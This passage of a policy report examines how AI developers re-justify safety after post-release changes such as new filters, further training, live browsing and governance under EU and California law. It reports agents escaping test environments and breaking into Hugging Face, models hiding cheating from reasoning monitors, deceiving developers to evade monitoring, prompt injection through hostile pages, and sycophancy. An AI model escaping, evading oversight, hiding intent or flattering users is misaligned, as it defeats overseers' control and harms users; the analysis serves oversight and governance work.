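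OpenAI uses this argument to exempt models fine-tuned from one below the High threshold, saying they "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures". The exemption also covers distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original) and storing the weights at lower precision.

Skipping a test is sensible for a model far below the threshold. A little training on politeness is very unlikely to give expert-level virology ability to a model that has almost none. The case for skipping a test is weaker the closer the original model came to the threshold.

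The premise most open to doubt is that the release tests found the model's maximum capability, since OpenAI itself treats a one-time test as a lower bound. A developer who compares an updated model with its release score may therefore be using a baseline that was too low.

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it scores 60% on a hacking test. At release, the model scores 40% with the best available scaffold. A year later, the same weights score 54% with a better scaffold. The developer then retrains the model, which adds 7 points with either scaffold. The update looks safe if the developer tests it with the old scaffold, where it scores 47%, but with the new one it scores 61%, which is over the threshold. The developer should test with current scaffolds and compare the result with the threshold, not just with the previous score.

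Small increases also add up. If a developer skips the full assessment for any update that raises a score by up to 3%, ten updates could raise it by 34%, since $1.03^{10} \approx 1.34$. Comparing each update with the last version that had a full assessment would prevent this.

Tools can make a model more capable without any further training. OpenAI classed Astra as Critical because, "with the right tools and access", it can discover new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. That finding is about the model and its tools together. If a developer tests a model without network access and connects it to a network after release, the model may be able to do things it could not do in the tests.

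Filters also affect whether an old test result still applies. In September 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported results for GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. These results help in judging what might happen if the classifiers failed, and they stay useful if OpenAI improves them. They can't show how often a customer would see the same behaviour with the classifiers on. Anyone relying on an old result should first check which tools and filters the testers used.

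Developers sometimes misjudge what a model can do. Constantin reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. OpenAI had not released that model, but a product team makes the same kind of judgement when it skips tests because it expects no new capability.

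OpenAI can reply that it already allows for these errors. It tests for what a determined adversary could extract, adds safety margins, and has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. This is a good answer for small updates to a model that the company has classified cautiously, but it doesn't address faults unrelated to capability. No test of hacking or biology would have caught the flattery in the April 2025 version of GPT-4o.

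### A change that only adds protection

Developers can defend new filters, stricter instructions and safety training without making any claim about the model's capabilities. They already approved the system with its old protections, so if the change removes none of those, gives nobody new access and doesn't make the model more dangerous in other ways, the new system must be at least as safe as the approved one. This argument can justify a quick correction even to a very capable model.

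OpenAI uses a version of this idea in its European reporting. It sees no need for a routine update to its model report if a model is "considered similarly safe or safer". Its Preparedness Framework also says that "many safeguards can be reused across different deployments", so most deployments may need few new safeguards and little extra stress-testing.

The conclusion follows only if the change removes nothing. A new classifier often replaces an old one, and it may miss some requests the old one caught even if it catches more overall. The developer can run both on the same set of harmful requests and look for any that only the old classifier blocked. If it finds any, it can keep both running until it has fixed the new one.

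A developer may also use a new safeguard to justify wider access. Suppose that 100 harmful requests succeed each month. A new filter stops 80% of them, and the developer then opens the product to ten times as many people. If the newcomers misuse it at the same rate, 200 harmful requests will succeed each month, twice as many as before. The filter worked as promised, but the developer treated adding it and widening access as one decision, which is easy to do because safeguards normally do justify access.

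More protection can do harm in other ways. The new classifier for Claude Fable 5 sometimes blocks ordinary debugging, which could delay a programmer fixing a security flaw. Safety training can also cause unintended changes in behaviour. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 did slightly worse on factual questions.

Safety training might make a model harder to monitor. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to catch if it writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat. If training penalises such statements, the model could learn to omit them and still cheat, which would make its reasoning look better but the cheating harder to detect. During training and before deployment, OpenAI measures how easily it can monitor its models. It would be wise to repeat this measurement after any later safety training.

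It is also hard to show that a changed system is "at least as safe" if the original had no standard to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, criticizes the framework's sections on safeguards for generally giving no level of assurance. A developer could require, for instance, that skilled testers need at least 50 hours to find a universal jailbreak, and then check whether the changed system still meets that standard.

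The developers' best reply is that delay is dangerous too, because people can keep using a known attack while staff test a filter against it. That is a good reason to put a narrow filter in place immediately and finish testing it by a fixed date, but not to widen access before the tests are done.

### A small release that can be undone

A developer who can't show that a change is harmless may still argue that it can afford to find out:

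1. At first, only a small or trusted group gets the change.
2. Monitoring will reveal any serious problem while the group is still small.
3. The developer can then undo the change.
4. Any harm before then will be small, so a full assessment can wait.

OpenAI lists gradual deployment, "with careful monitoring to detect instances of abuse", among its possible safeguards. It released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, this way. Selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work, got the model on 5 November 2026, and the company planned to extend it to all approved customers in that tier over the following weeks (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

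A model can pose a large risk even when few people have access to it. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of them were previously unknown. Someone who stole one account could do a great deal of damage with a model like that.

A pilot can also be too small to reveal a rare fault. Suppose a product has 10 million sessions a month and a change introduces a fault that causes serious harm once in every 100,000 sessions. If the developer gives the change to 1% of users for a week, those users will have about 23,000 sessions, and the chance that the harm occurs even once is about 21%. Once everyone has the change, the fault will cause serious harm about 100 times a month. If the pilot users are trusted customers, the developer will learn even less about what attackers would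 do.

Reversing a change doesn't undo the harm it has already caused. If an agent sends a private file to a stranger, restoring last week's version won't get the file back. An exploit still works after the developer has withdrawn the model that wrote it. An agent can also send a lot of data before the developer stops it. When a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI's monitor detected this quickly, but the company still took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to 日本時事新聞.

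Rollback is a poor defence against the severe risks that OpenAI tracks. Its Preparedness Framework covers a capability only if the resulting harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people would feel it immediately or that nobody could feasibly prevent it once the process had begun. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately when considering how misaligned models might cause a catastrophe from inside the company. The same distinction would be useful for product changes.

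Some faults appear only in use, as OpenAI found with GPT-3. A small release is probably the best test for a bad tone or too many refusals. But the developer should decide beforehand what it will count, how many sessions it needs and what result would make it withdraw the change. Otherwise staff will be tempted to discount a bad sign, as OpenAI did when experienced testers thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off.

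### Live browsing, claim by claim

The chatbot described earlier answered from its weights alone until the developer connected it to a live browser. The developer will have made several claims at release, and the browser affects them differently. The tests below are the smallest that would give useful evidence about each claim.

| Claim at release | What it depends on | With live browsing | Smallest useful test |
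|---|---|---|---|
| A novice gets little help with a biological weapon | The weights, and the tools that testers used | Probably holds if testers gave the model web access; otherwise unknown | Repeat only the tasks that involve looking things up or ordering materials, with the browser on and refusals removed |
| The model refuses dangerous requests | The weights, the system prompt and where the request appears | Uncertain, because a request can now arrive in a web page | Put the same requests in users' messages and in web pages, and compare the refusals |
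| Classifiers catch most of what the model fails to refuse | Which text the classifiers read | Uncertain | Use pages with known harmful text, and check that the classifiers read both the pages and the model's tool calls |
| The model can't act on outside systems | The lack of a connection | No longer holds | Ask the model to submit a form on a test site that should be off limits |
| Strangers can't use the model to steal a user's data | The lack of a connection and of strangers' text | No longer holds | Give the model a made-up secret and have it read pages that try to extract it |
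| Monitoring catches misuse in time | Which activity reaches the logs | Uncertain | Stage some harmful browsing sessions and time the alerts |

Under "system architecture", OpenAI lists a model's lack of any means to act as one possible protection against misalignment. This protection comes from how the product is built, so it ends when the product gets a connection, however well the model behaves. The tests for the two claims that no longer hold can't make those claims true again, but they can show whether the new controls on the browser are good enough to replace them.

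The argument from unchanged capability covers only the claim about biological weapons, and only if the original testers used similar tools. The argument from added protection doesn't apply, because a browser gives the model a new ability. A small release could help uncover clumsy searches or false refusals. It would help much less with data theft, because attackers may not bother to write hostile pages until the product is popular.

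The test with the made-up secret shows how much a modest number of trials can establish. If the model reads 300 hostile pages without leaking the secret, the developer can be 95% confident that the leak rate on such pages is below about 1%, because

$$(1-0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

Showing a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 pages without a leak. Both figures apply only to pages like those tested, and real attackers will study the product and write better ones. Some of the testers should do the same, and the developer should keep every successful page for later tests.

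The developer could start with what OpenAI calls "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past simpler and weaker versions of the security controls. For the browser, this might be a crude block on forbidden sites. If the model can't get around the crude block even when testers ask it to, that is some evidence that the real block will hold. If it can, the developer needs to test the real block much more thoroughly.

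If the model leaks the secret, the developer could give it stored pages instead of live ones, as Lockdown Mode does in ChatGPT. The developer would still need the tests for refusals and classifiers, because stored pages can also contain a stranger's instructions. Users would lose live information such as today's train times but keep most of the value of a search tool.

### Writing down what would end the justification

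The browser case would be easier if the original approval had included the sentence "This assessment assumes that the chatbot has no network connection." The engineer adding the browser would then know that someone had to review the assessment again.

OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, the company records why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The Safety Advisory Group and outside experts can contribute. The rule makes the developer think about later changes while it still remembers the assumptions behind its tests.

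A condition is useful only if somebody will notice when it comes true. For the chatbot, the developer might write:

- **New connections:** a safety reviewer must approve any tool that reads outside text or sends data out.
- **Better techniques:** the capability team repeats its hacking test when a public scaffold gets substantially more out of comparable models.
- **Weaker filters:** the safeguards team reviews the assessment if a jailbreak works on more than an agreed share of dangerous requests.
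- **Age:** someone reviews the assessment after six months even if nothing seems to have changed.

The last condition covers problems that nobody foresaw. OpenAI would probably not have listed flattery as a condition for reopening its assessment of GPT-4o, because it had no release test for flattery.

It also helps to divide the justification into separate claims, as Anthropic does in its August 2026 report. In the part on misaligned models, Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. It then lists limitations, such as the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale. A reviewer can ask which of these claims a proposed change affects, instead of deciding whether the whole report is out of date.

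Some industries call such a document a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration because it can't yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. It is still working on a framework for them.

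OpenAI has since tied this documentation to its research systems by requiring every research job in which a model acts as an agent to link to an approved safety case, Raj reports. That gives staff a reason to write the case before they start. The rule covers only research jobs, so it wouldn't apply to an engineer who adds a browser to a product. A developer could copy the idea by blocking new tools until a named reviewer confirms that the original assumptions still hold.

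### Events that trigger a reassessment

OpenAI has published detailed triggers, but they are spread over two frameworks. The Preparedness Framework can require new reports when OpenAI adds features, lets customers fine-tune an existing model, or releases its weights. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. The review trigger is useful for corrections because the evidence can come from a jailbreak or an incident, even when nobody has changed the product.

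The Frontier Governance Framework adds an option between a full assessment and none. OpenAI may run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model, or when it has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It uses the results to decide whether it needs more safeguards or an updated model report. For most changes after release, these evaluations are about the right amount of work. But OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run them, so a team could skip them without breaking the rule.

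OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the model reports for its most capable models. Regular reviews catch a series of small changes that no one considered important individually. They can also come too late, since a browser added the day after one review might be in use for nearly six months before the next.

Anthropic relies more on regular reports. Its August 2026 report assesses several models together, and the company lists changes to its policy since the previous report, including changes to the dates a report covers and the rules for reviewing it. For the safeguards it described in 2025, any change that might materially weaken its argument also triggered the 30-day deadline for an investigation. Using both is better than using either alone, because regular reports can find accumulated changes and the deadline can deal with a sudden one.

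Anthropic's thresholds still leave a lot to judgement. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, recommends that the company replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. This would make it harder to decide after the fact that a change was too small to count. However, quantitative thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to measure the risks, and nobody has a good test yet for some of them. OpenAI calls its own approach to harmful manipulation exploratory for that reason.

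METR lists timetables for testing among the elements that safety frameworks share, and gives tests before deployment, during training and after deployment as examples. A timetable sets dates for retesting, but if a tool is added or a filter changes between tests, staff still have to decide whether the earlier result is usable.

In August 2026 OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The new version does not seem to have appeared by late November, and the latest public version is still from April 2025. CNA reported in November that OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical under its safety framework.

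This is awkward because OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. For cybersecurity, it also said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. It paused some work on Astra and described safeguards for critical capabilities in *Path to Astra* in September, which may satisfy the rule about halting development. But anyone judging a later change to Astra must now piece together the requirements from the old framework and several blog posts, and a small team under time pressure could easily miss a requirement.

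### Who can approve the change

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the chief executive or a deputy, who makes the decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members for renewable one-year terms. They also appoint its chair, who decides what the group recommends if necessary. The group can recommend going ahead, ask for more tests of the safeguards or propose different release conditions.

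The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to take away its leaders' power to override the group. The case for this is fairly strong, since the people who can reject the group's advice are also responsible for the company's sales. One argument against it is that a single person with clear authority can act faster in an emergency. A compromise would be to let leaders restrict a product without the group's agreement but require that agreement before they expand it.

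It is less clear which changes to a released product have to go to the group. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its judgements about whether protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" allows a product team to decide alone. Adding a browser after release doesn't trigger the safety reviews that OpenAI requires between stages, because the chatbot is already in the last stage.

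The board committee has more power before a release than after it. OpenAI has said that the committee can delay a launch until the company has dealt with safety concerns. After the launch, the committee receives monitoring reports, which can show that a change went badly, but only once users already have it. The committee can also demand other information. In principle, it can review a decision to add a browser, and the full board can reverse that decision, but in practice someone has to tell the committee about the browser first.

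In the EU, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited also oversee systemic risk under the Frontier Governance Framework, because that company is the legal provider of OpenAI's largest models there. If OpenAI materially changes the framework, it presents the change to both the Irish directors and the board committee and publishes the reasons within 30 days. The framework sets no such deadline for publishing changes to a released model, so outsiders may find it easier to follow changes to the framework than changes to the models.

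OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, though OpenAI limits this for highly sensitive information. They can also report a suspected breach of the framework. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's disclosure policy lets any employee propose that the company publish an incident, and the group decides when staff disagree. These rights are less useful if the product team never sent the change to the group, because there will be no recommendation to request.

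The four outside firms that OpenAI admitted in November will study its models and safeguards, according to ITPro, but they don't fill this gap because OpenAI still makes the decisions.

A developer's on-call staff should be able to switch off a tool or tighten a filter immediately, without committee approval, and explain it the next day. Anything that gives the model a new power or lets more people use it should need approval from a safety reviewer outside the product team. Further training should need the same approval, because even training meant to make a model safer can change its behaviour in other areas. Changes that might cause severe harm should go to the most senior safety body. The reviewer needs the authority to reject a change and time to read the original assessment.

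### The dispute over the Preparedness team

People disagree about who now does this kind of review at OpenAI. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity.

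"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said in a statement that The Next Web added on 18 August to its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). The spokesperson said that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

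Neither account disputes that senior people in existing teams are responsible for particular risks. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run the Preparedness team since February, has moved to work on the implications of AI that can improve itself. The accounts differ mainly on whether what remains is still a Preparedness team. For someone proposing a product change, it matters more whether one person has the time and authority to consider all its risks together.

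Leads who each assess a product change for their own area can miss risks that fall outside it. With a browser, for example, a cybersecurity lead might worry about attacks on websites and a biology lead about orders for laboratory materials. Each could reasonably conclude that the browser adds little risk in their own area, and neither would necessarily check whether private data could leak through web addresses. Jain could combine the assessments, since all the leads report to her, but that depends on how many product changes reach her and how closely she can examine them.

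Risk specialists who work in the teams that build the systems hear about changes earlier, and engineers are more likely to act on their advice. The Next Web also points out that a central team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on. But specialists in a product team may find it harder to oppose a launch that their colleagues want.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September over faults that Jain described publicly, so it could still stop a release after the reorganisation. But Astra was a new model nearing launch, when many people expect a safety decision, so this is weaker evidence that anyone would stop a new tool for a model that customers already have.

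## What the law requires after release

OpenAI can decide whether adding a browser to a chatbot requires a safety review under its own framework. But for its largest models, it must also follow laws in the European Union and California. Those laws apply mainly to the model, while many corrections developers make after release change only the product built around it.

### Which models the EU rules cover

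The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the company to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties continue after release, but the article doesn't list the changes that require a new assessment.

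That detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Developers can voluntarily adopt the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act but must show another way that it meets them.

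The chapter applies to models and "not AI systems", but developers must still consider the software a model is likely to be built into and the computing power it will have when it runs. A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model must also monitor the model as part of that chatbot. A filter or a browser can therefore matter legally only through its effect on the model's risks.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with the main pretraining run, and they count further development by the same company, before or after release, as part of the same model. On this reading, OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5 did not create a new model, so the company did not have to start a new risk assessment, but it could not treat the existing one as finished.

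Under the guidelines, someone who modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the modification would have to use more than $2 \times 10^{25}$. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, which spares small companies a great deal of paperwork. Computing is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is, because someone could train the refusals out of a downloadable model with very little computing, well below the limit.

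The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the rules don't yet fully cover some older snapshots still on sale.

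As of late November 2026, the Commission does not seem to have announced a fine against a model developer, which isn't surprising after less than four months. It can also request information without telling the public, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence about how closely it is watching developers.

### When a model report needs an update

A developer that follows the Code gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the developer's justification for accepting the systemic risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, the test results, the safeguards and the system prompt. The developer has to update it if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. The European Commission's text gives five examples of such grounds:

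- One of the conditions that the developer listed has come true.
- The model's capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do) or affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) have changed materially, for instance through further post-training, more tools or more computing power per answer.
- People use the model differently, or developers have built it into different systems.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
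- New evidence or better test methods suggest that the original assessment was materially wrong.

If the developer deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the update before releasing the change. It also has to complete the full risk assessment behind the update, though it can reuse any parts that are still appropriate. In other cases, such as when researchers discover a better way to test for hacking skills, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish the update.

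The AI Office gets access to the updated report within five business days of the company's internal approval. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the change, so customers may have been using the changed model for a week or more before a regulator reads the full report.

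A system prompt edit like xAI's to Grok would make the copy in the model report out of date. But the company would have to update the report immediately only if the new prompt materially undermined the case for accepting the risk. An instruction that produces offensive posts might not do that, because the Code is about harm on a much larger scale.

Developers also have to send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk they have identified. These exceptions apply only to the six-monthly update, so the developer still has to act if a new tool materially undermines the justification in the meantime.

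To use the "similarly safe or safer" exception, a developer compares the model with one it has already shown to be acceptably safe, and explains in the report why both models meet the criteria. The comparison depends partly on benchmark results, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The exception also removes the duties to publish a summary of the model report and to give outside evaluators free access for monitoring after release. This is sensible for a smaller copy of a well-tested model, but it would be risky for a model with new behavior, since a model can score the same on a benchmark and still behave quite differently with users.

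### How OpenAI words the rule

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published on 28 May, includes the Code's six-monthly review and three exceptions, but in looser wording.

| | The Code | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Every six months** | Send an updated report | Decide whether to update the report |
| **Exception for an unchanged model** | Capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed | Capabilities have not materially changed |
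| **Exception for a coming model** | The company will release a more capable model in less than a month | OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month |
| **Exception for a safe model** | Similarly safe or safer for each identified systemic risk | Similarly safe or safer under the Code's appendix |

OpenAI's wording differs most from the Code's in the exception for an unchanged model. OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o much more flattering, which is a change in propensities. Giving a model a browser changes its affordances. Neither change necessarily makes the model more capable, so OpenAI could skip the next six-monthly update under its own wording, but not under the Code's unless another exception applied.

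OpenAI's version of the exception for a coming model also depends on a plan, and plans can fall through, as happened when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company in that position should complete the update it skipped, but OpenAI's framework doesn't include that step.

OpenAI's framework also leaves out the Code's rule that the update must come before the developer releases a deliberate change. The Code includes a commitment to run lighter tests between full assessments at "appropriate trigger points", whereas OpenAI's framework makes these tests optional.

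OpenAI may still comply with the Code despite these differences, because it describes the published framework as a summary and the full version could be stricter. But outsiders can check a product change only against the published version, and an employee in a hurry may do the same. OpenAI could remove most of the differences by using the Code's wording.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after release. For example, a model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations would become a frontier model if its developer used another $2 \times 10^{25}$ on post-training. The strictest duties apply to developers with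 annual revenue above $500 million.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report includes the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and explain to what extent outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

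SB 53 requires each large developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" itself. There is a good argument for leaving this to developers, since the legislature can't predict which measurements will matter in two years and developers know their models best. But this approach also lets a company choose how often it has to report.

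OpenAI also uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet this requirement, but the framework doesn't contain the phrase "substantially modified". Its closest provision is a rule for updating model reports, which OpenAI limits to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI could argue that the framework's general description of risk assessment covers the point. The framework would still give a Californian official very little help in deciding whether a particular update needed a new transparency report.

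An older Californian law on training data, AB 2013, does define a substantial modification as any update that materially changes how a generative AI system or service works or performs, including by retraining or fine-tuning. A court might use this definition as a guide, but AB 2013 covers systems and services, while SB 53 covers models.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, normally every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. The law doesn't require similar summaries for customers' use. After release, the state may receive no further information about a model unless the developer substantially modifies it or reports an incident.

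SB 53 also requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks. If they don't, the attorney general can sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, which is probably the law's most important effect on changes after release. But it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to write "may" instead of "will", because a framework with few firm promises is easy to comply with.

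Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It isn't clear how this applies to old documents. If a system card accurately describes a filter and the developer removes that filter six months later, a customer who then reads the card will wrongly believe the filter is still in place. Adding a date and a short correction to the card would avoid the problem and take almost no effort.

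New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it applies to frontier models and requires large developers to publish their safety practices. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one occurred, and violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois is due to require audits from 2028. How useful those audits are for the post-release changes covered in this report will depend on whether auditors examine a developer's record of product changes or only its published framework.

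### Deadlines after an incident

The EU and California define an incident quite differently. Deadlines under the EU's Code start when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved, while California's start when the developer discovers the incident.

| Event | First report under the EU Code | Report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure** | 2 days | 15 days, if the harm results from a catastrophic risk |
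| **Serious cybersecurity breach** | 5 days | 15 days, if it involves the model's weights and injures someone, or if the harm results from a catastrophic risk |
| **A death** | 10 days | 15 days, if it results from loss of control, interference with the weights or a catastrophic risk |
| **Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights** | 15 days | 15 days, if it is a bodily injury from loss of control or interference with the weights, or results from a catastrophic risk |
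| **A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring** | No separate deadline | 15 days, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

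Suppose a customer's agent breaks into another company's server and copies its customer records, causing $2 million in damage but injuring nobody. Under the Code, the developer should report this as a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Under California law, the developer probably doesn't have to report it, unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

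The Code also requires the developer to send further information at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report includes an analysis of the cause and any safeguards that failed. Two days is a very short time to investigate damage to a power grid, but the developer can state in the first report what it doesn't yet know. The developer's on-call staff have good reason to save logs before rolling back a change, because the rollback may destroy the evidence they need.

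California keeps incident reports out of public records. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of the reports without names. This confidentiality should make companies more willing to report, but researchers won't be able to connect an incident with a particular model or correction.

### Three changes under the two laws

Suppose a developer makes three separate changes to a chatbot whose model falls under both laws. The developer adds a classifier that checks the model's replies, trains the model further to make its tone friendlier, and connects it to the live internet.

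| Change | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **New output classifier** | Usually no immediate update to the model report, but the developer records the new safeguard | Probably no new transparency report |
| **Further post-training** | An update before release if capabilities or propensities change enough to undermine the justification materially | A new report if the developer considers the model substantially modified |
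| **New internet tool** | An update if the tool materially undermines the justification, probably before release | Unclear |

The classifier is the easiest case because the European Commission's text lists output filtering as an example of a safety measure, and a stricter filter normally strengthens the justification. The developer must still keep a detailed description of its safeguards up to date in case the AI Office asks for it. The answer can change if the new filter replaces an old one and misses dangerous replies the old one caught.

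A company might also put lighter filters on the same weights, as Anthropic does for Claude Mythos 5. The Code requires a model report to describe the different versions on the market and how their safeguards differ. That suggests a company should report a product with weaker safeguards even if it hasn't retrained the model. Under SB 53, it is hard to call that product a modified version of the model, since the weights are identical.

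Post-training changes the weights and therefore the model, but it is hard to decide whether the change is material. If the friendlier tone only makes the model slightly more polite, neither law requires anything. If the model starts telling users to stop taking their medicine because that is what they want to hear, it has become dangerous, but perhaps not in a way that these laws cover. The four areas in OpenAI's framework are cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Manipulation is the closest match, but OpenAI describes it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with influence operations and election interference as examples. A model that flatters people because its training rewarded flattery doesn't fit that description well.

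SB 53 is narrower still, because its catastrophic risks don't include manipulation. A developer could reasonably conclude that neither law required it to report an update like GPT-4o's, although ordinary consumer law may fill part of this gap.

The internet tool is the hardest case. The Code gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can require an update to the report. But the strict deadline, which requires the developer to finish the update before release, applies to "a deliberate change to a model". The better reading seems to be that adding a browser counts as such a change, because the Code treats new tools as a change in the model's own affordances. This reading also fits the purpose of the deadline, which is to make companies think about a new risk before their customers face it. A lawyer could argue instead that a browser changes only the chatbot, since the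 chapter covers models and not systems. The developer would then have a reasonable time after releasing the browser to update the report.

SB 53 is even less clear on whether adding a browser to a model is a substantial modification. It defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A browser gives the model much more influence over virtual environments, so adding one could be a substantial modification under this definition. But the law defines a frontier model by its training, and adding a browser involves no training. The developer's framework should settle the question, but OpenAI's framework does not.

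A careful developer would treat the browser as a covered change under both laws. This adds little work, because the developer needs to repeat its tests for leaks, hostile pages and monitoring anyway. It could then publish a short addendum to the system card, as OpenAI did for GPT-5 in October 2025. For the classifier, a dated entry in the internal record is enough if the comparison with the old filter went well.

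Official examples would help smaller teams more than another definition of "material". A statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act site, written for the day the Code was published, recommends reviewing the chapter regularly, for instance every two years. That is a long time for a product that changes every month, and the AI Office could publish worked cases like these three much sooner.

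### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws much older than SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to a whole community. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state hasn't yet named.

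The case concerns the testing of unreleased models, not a change to a product. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to the complaint, the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and in the weeks before it OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

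Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely monitored, didn't follow its own internal policies, and obstructed his investigation. OpenAI itself told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

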